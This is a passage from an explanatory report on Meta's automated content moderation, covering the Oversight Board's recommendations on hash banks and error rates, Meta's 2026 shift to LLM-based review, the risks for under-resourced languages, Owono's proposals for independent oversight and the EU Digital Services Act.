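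This would have made a real difference to the cartoon, which stayed in the bank for a month after the alert. The suspension may be more valuable than the deadline, because it prevents further removals if the review is late. But the 36 hours cover only the time between detecting a spike and the review, while the Board wanted a target that ran until Meta had restored the posts. Meta said it was still working on guidance for restoring them. A picture that few people share may also never produce a spike, even if it was wrongly added to the bank. The circuit breaker probably protects those pictures better, since it needs only a few successful appeals.

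In *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), the Oversight Board considered symbols that hate groups use but that can also have other meanings. It asked Meta for a system like the new one for banks, to detect when action against a listed symbol was removing large numbers of permitted posts. In its own *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations*, Meta promised to keep using the system for banks. As of its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still assessing the Board's request.

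### Would published error rates mislead?

Meta rejected the third recommendation outright. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people without enough context and would give an incomplete picture, because matching is one part of a larger system. A later step might correct an error made at the first. Meta said it would keep working towards broader public measures of accuracy instead.

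The Board argued for publication because it believed nobody can govern the technology effectively without objective measures of its accuracy. Meta had told the Board that it usually audited banks one at a time, and that it was hard to combine the results into a figure for a whole rule because banks do different things. Meta was working on a unified measure. The Board thought that until Meta had one, it could not tell whether matching worked better for some rules than for others, and had no benchmark to improve on.

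Meta is right that a single error rate can mislead. Suppose a bank holds 10,000 images, ten of which reviewers added by mistake, for an error rate of 0.1 percent. If one of the ten is a popular cartoon, those mistakes might cause 5,000 of the bank's 25,000 removals, or 20 percent. Someone who saw only the error rate would think the bank was almost perfect. Publishing both figures would solve this problem. The Board formally recommended that Meta publish, alongside the error rates, how content enters the banks and what the company was doing to reduce errors. In its reasoning, it also called for the volume of content affected and examples of errors. This information would supply much of the context Meta said was missing.

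In its reply, Meta also objected to figures for individual banks, but the Board had asked for figures for each rule. Meta's argument about later corrections fits this case badly, because appeals corrected 210 removals while other people's posts stayed down until the Board intervened.

The Center for Democracy & Technology had suggested that Meta start more modestly, by disclosing how large its bank was and how quickly it was growing. It noted that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that runs a shared database of hashes, already published such basic facts, including that its database covered 320,000 distinct images and videos. The size of a bank does not show how accurate it is, but knowing it would help outsiders interpret any count of errors.

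Meta's refusal to publish error rates also makes its fixes hard to judge. The circuit breaker and the 36-hour reviews may have greatly reduced the damage from images wrongly added to its banks, and Meta could have had the evidence to prove it if it had published error rates since 2022.

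## Meta's turn to AI enforcement and Owono's case for outside oversight

In January 2025 Meta narrowed its automated enforcement. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that its filters had previously scanned for every kind of violation. They would now look for illegal content and serious violations, and Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, Zuckerberg added that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, estimated in the accompanying announcement, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

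A classifier typically gives each post a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the software removes it. A higher threshold leaves up more permitted posts, such as breast cancer awareness pictures, but also more posts that break the rules. Owono denounced Meta's retreat from moderation and warned that it would lead to more censorship. She may have meant that harassment also silences people by driving them off a platform.

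Meta was expanding its use of generative AI at the same time, and 14 months later it announced that newer models would take over much of its human reviewers' work.

### The 2026 plan

In March 2026 Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years", wherever the new systems had consistently outperformed its current methods. It would also rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these vendors included Accenture and that the new tools were built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Meta expects LLMs to handle satire and changing slang better than older classifiers, which often struggle with both.

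Meta said it was making the change because the new systems would catch more serious violations, make fewer mistakes and spare people the repetitive review of graphic content. In early tests, they found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80 percent. They caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

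These results are impressive, but most concern fraud and impersonation, where the person posting is trying to deceive and the clues are often technical. They are weak evidence of how the same systems would treat a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta also left out the starting rates, so a 60 percent cut in mistakes could mean a drop from 10 percent to 4 percent or from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

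The change then happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads, a broader claim than Meta's target for certain types of content.

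The newspaper's sources said that Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and pointed to quality. In its tests, language models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations. The reduction in errors is an improvement, but a modest one for such a large change. Employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few ways of measuring performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

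In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's assurance in March that people would keep a key role in those appeals.

### How often Meta removes posts by mistake

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct. It was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also gives a more flattering figure for the same mistakes, which made up less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted.

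According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's error rate had therefore fallen from as much as 13 percent to about 8 percent, while Facebook's had hardly changed. Language models may account for some of the improvement on Instagram, but the figures combine removals by software with removals by people, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new models from that of the higher thresholds.

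Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, which is its estimate of the share of what people see that breaks the nudity rule. The estimate fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Part of the fall could come from a change in measurement, because Meta said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too and that its next reports would reflect this. Comparisons with earlier years are even harder because Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, warned that a lower count of violations after that date does not necessarily mean less harmful content.

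Averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. The timing of such failures matters most around elections. In an October 2026 statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterms. They also criticised it for enforcing its fraud rules too strictly against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The co-chairs did not say whether a language model had made either mistake. They said Meta's safeguards should have caught the first, and the second should have gone to its expert reviewers. They also complained that Meta still publishes counts of its activity around elections instead of measures of how well its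 enforcement works.

### Languages with little training data

In her March 2026 essay for Just Security responding to Meta's plan, Owono called AI's ability to keep up with billions of daily posts undeniable. But she raised serious questions about how well it understands "culture, humor, and legitimate political criticism", particularly in languages with less training data. She also warned that the plan could worsen inequities that researchers had already documented.

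Those inequities are real. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, cites documents leaked by the Meta whistleblower Frances Haugen. They showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. In 2022, after an independent review that the Board had requested, Meta acknowledged serious failures that particularly affected Arabic speakers, as Owono recounted that year.

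This evidence concerns older systems. Language models may do better because they can apply what they learn from one language to another. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. When Meta announced the plan, the Oversight Board listed better moderation in low-resource languages among the potential benefits, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board sounded more hopeful than Owono about these languages, but it also warned about bias, invented outputs, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language.

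But a system can process a language and still misclassify what people write in it. According to EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology found in 2025 that labelled datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained inaccuracies and bias, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages. Meta's new models could have a similar problem because they learn partly from human reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers regularly misread a dialect, the models may learn the same errors.

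Meta's worldwide averages cannot settle the question. Suppose Meta makes 100 million removals, 90 million in well-resourced languages with a 7 percent error rate and 10 million in other languages with a 27 percent error rate. The overall error rate is 9 percent, about the same as Facebook's. Now suppose new models lower the error rate to 5 percent in the well-resourced languages but raise it to 35 percent in the others. The overall rate falls to 8 percent, so Meta could truthfully report progress even though speakers of the less-resourced languages are worse off.

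Owono's fear is therefore well founded given the older systems' record, but it is unproven for the new ones. Meta could test it by publishing precision for each language before and after the change.

### From Lex Platformia to a "third way"

Owono's remedy grew out of an idea she set out in 2022 in *Twitter, Elon, Ye, and the “Lex Platformia”*, published by Just Security. She used the name Lex Platformia for the emerging rules on what people may say on platforms, how moderation works and what penalties follow a violation. She later compared them to the *lex mercatoria*, the commercial law that medieval merchants developed for themselves. She wanted different people to write the rules, enforce them and supervise both tasks, with the Oversight Board's decisions serving as "case law".

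She saw signs that the idea was spreading. Three months after the Board published an opinion on private addresses, Google began letting people ask it to remove their contact details from search results. Spotify had set up a safety council, and Elon Musk had promised one for Twitter. These examples are weak evidence of an emerging law, because Google and Spotify may have had other reasons and Musk never created the council. The comparison with merchants is also strained, because merchants largely made rules for their own dealings with each other, while a platform writes rules for users who have no vote on them. Owono partly answered this in 2026, when she said such a system needs effective outside accountability.

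Owono's 2026 essay describes outside oversight as a "third way" between company self-regulation and state enforcement. She distrusts governments because some have used false news or child protection to justify censorship, as Gabon did when it suspended Facebook and TikTok. She wants several independent layers (oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users) to counterbalance both companies and governments. She proposes the same oversight for AI developers, citing Anthropic's decision to weaken a safety pledge and the unpublished decisions of OpenAI's safety committee.

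Owono asks companies to create oversight bodies that can make binding decisions and choose their own members from open nominations. These bodies should have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks, include members from a range of professions, and receive money from more than one company. They should publish how companies respond to their decisions, in plain wording and several languages. Investors should treat the findings as relevant to a company's value.

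### The Board as a model

Owono admits that the Oversight Board meets only some of these demands. The recommendations that could change a classifier or a language model are not binding, and she relies on publicity to make up for this. She wants the Board to tell the people who contributed to a case what happened to the recommendations, and to present its annual report directly to Meta's directors, who would make it available to shareholders.

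She cites a study by the TechForward Investors initiative of 52 listed US companies, in which those with formal accountability structures had less volatile share prices. That is a correlation, and steadier companies may be more likely to set up such structures. Investor pressure would also be limited at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

Critics also object that the Board acts after the harm. Owono's own example of its power fits the objection, since Meta restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overturned its removal. She agrees that case-by-case review is too slow for AI. The Board has since moved closer to what she wants. By October 2026 it had received early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system and was preparing industry-wide guidance on how to route posts to human reviewers, handle appeals and audit the models. Confidential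 access lets the Board raise problems early, but outsiders cannot judge what it saw or whether Meta listened.

Membership is another weakness. The Board now recruits its own members, and the current 21 come from every continent, but Owono still wants more people from outside North America and Europe, fewer lawyers, and more creators, young people and AI annotators. She thinks Meta's AI plan makes this especially urgent. A member who speaks Amharic might recognise a joke that a model had misclassified as a threat. But 21 people cannot cover the languages of billions of users, so a more diverse Board would help most in choosing cases and asking Meta the right questions.

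Owono says that the Board has remained independent even though Meta is its only funder, but she would prefer an industry-wide fund, similar to the universal service funds that helped expand internet access. With such a fund, no single company could end the oversight by withdrawing its money. She does not say who would make companies pay. If governments did, they would gain some influence over a body she wants to keep independent of them.

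The host of Ctrl-Alt-Speech asked Owono and Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, about critics' complaint that the Board is expensive for the number of cases it hears. Carozza conceded that it was expensive for a human-rights institution but said it cost less than a hundredth of one percent of Meta's annual turnover. That shows Meta can afford the Board but doesn't show whether the money is well spent. Carozza proposed judging the Board by how many people its recommendations help, and mentioned the hundreds of millions who can now read Meta's policies in their own language.

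Defending the Oversight Board's influence, Owono said one of its recommendations had led Meta to label AI-generated content. She also said Meta now tells users when it removes a post at a government's request and, where the law allows, which authority asked. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* supports part of this, giving notification rates "approaching 100%" for content restricted under local law. These changes are useful because people learn more about a decision, but they are weaker evidence that the Board can make decisions more accurate.

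### What EU law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law with extra duties for the largest platforms, requires Meta to meet several of these requests in Europe.

| Subject | What Owono or the Board wants | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The Board wants Meta to tell users when automation removed a post | A statement of reasons that names the rule and discloses any use of automation to find the content or decide on it (Article 17) |
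| Appeals | The Board wants a person to review appeals against automated nudity removals | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and automation alone may not decide them (Article 20) |
| Accuracy | The Board wants audits and published error rates | Platforms must report indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate of their automation (Article 15), and the largest must do so for each official EU language (Article 42) |
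| Prevention | Owono wants oversight bodies to act before harm occurs | The largest platforms must assess risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them (Article 34) |

Meta would break the Act's rule on appeals if software alone rejected a European user's complaint, but the Act does not clearly require a person to examine every complaint afresh. Meta might comply by having a reviewer spend a few seconds approving a model's answer. EFF asks for more. It wants human moderators to decide appeals and users to be able to supply context.

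Reporting accuracy by language comes closest to addressing Owono's concern, but it covers only the EU's 24 official languages. It will help speakers of Maltese or Latvian, but it leaves out Arabic, Kiswahili and most of the languages of Cameroon, where she grew up. The Act itself does not say how to calculate an error rate, so platforms could base their figures only on appeals.

Oversight under the Act also differs from Owono's third way. The European Commission, a public authority, supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has far more power than the Oversight Board, but Owono wants a layer of oversight that is independent of governments too. The Act does provide for independent bodies that hear users' disputes with platforms, but their decisions do not bind the company, unlike the Board's rulings on posts.

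Legal duties have not guaranteed good appeals either. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaching the Act, partly because Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. The user's explanation may be the best context available to a reviewer or model judging a joke or political cartoon in a language with little training data.
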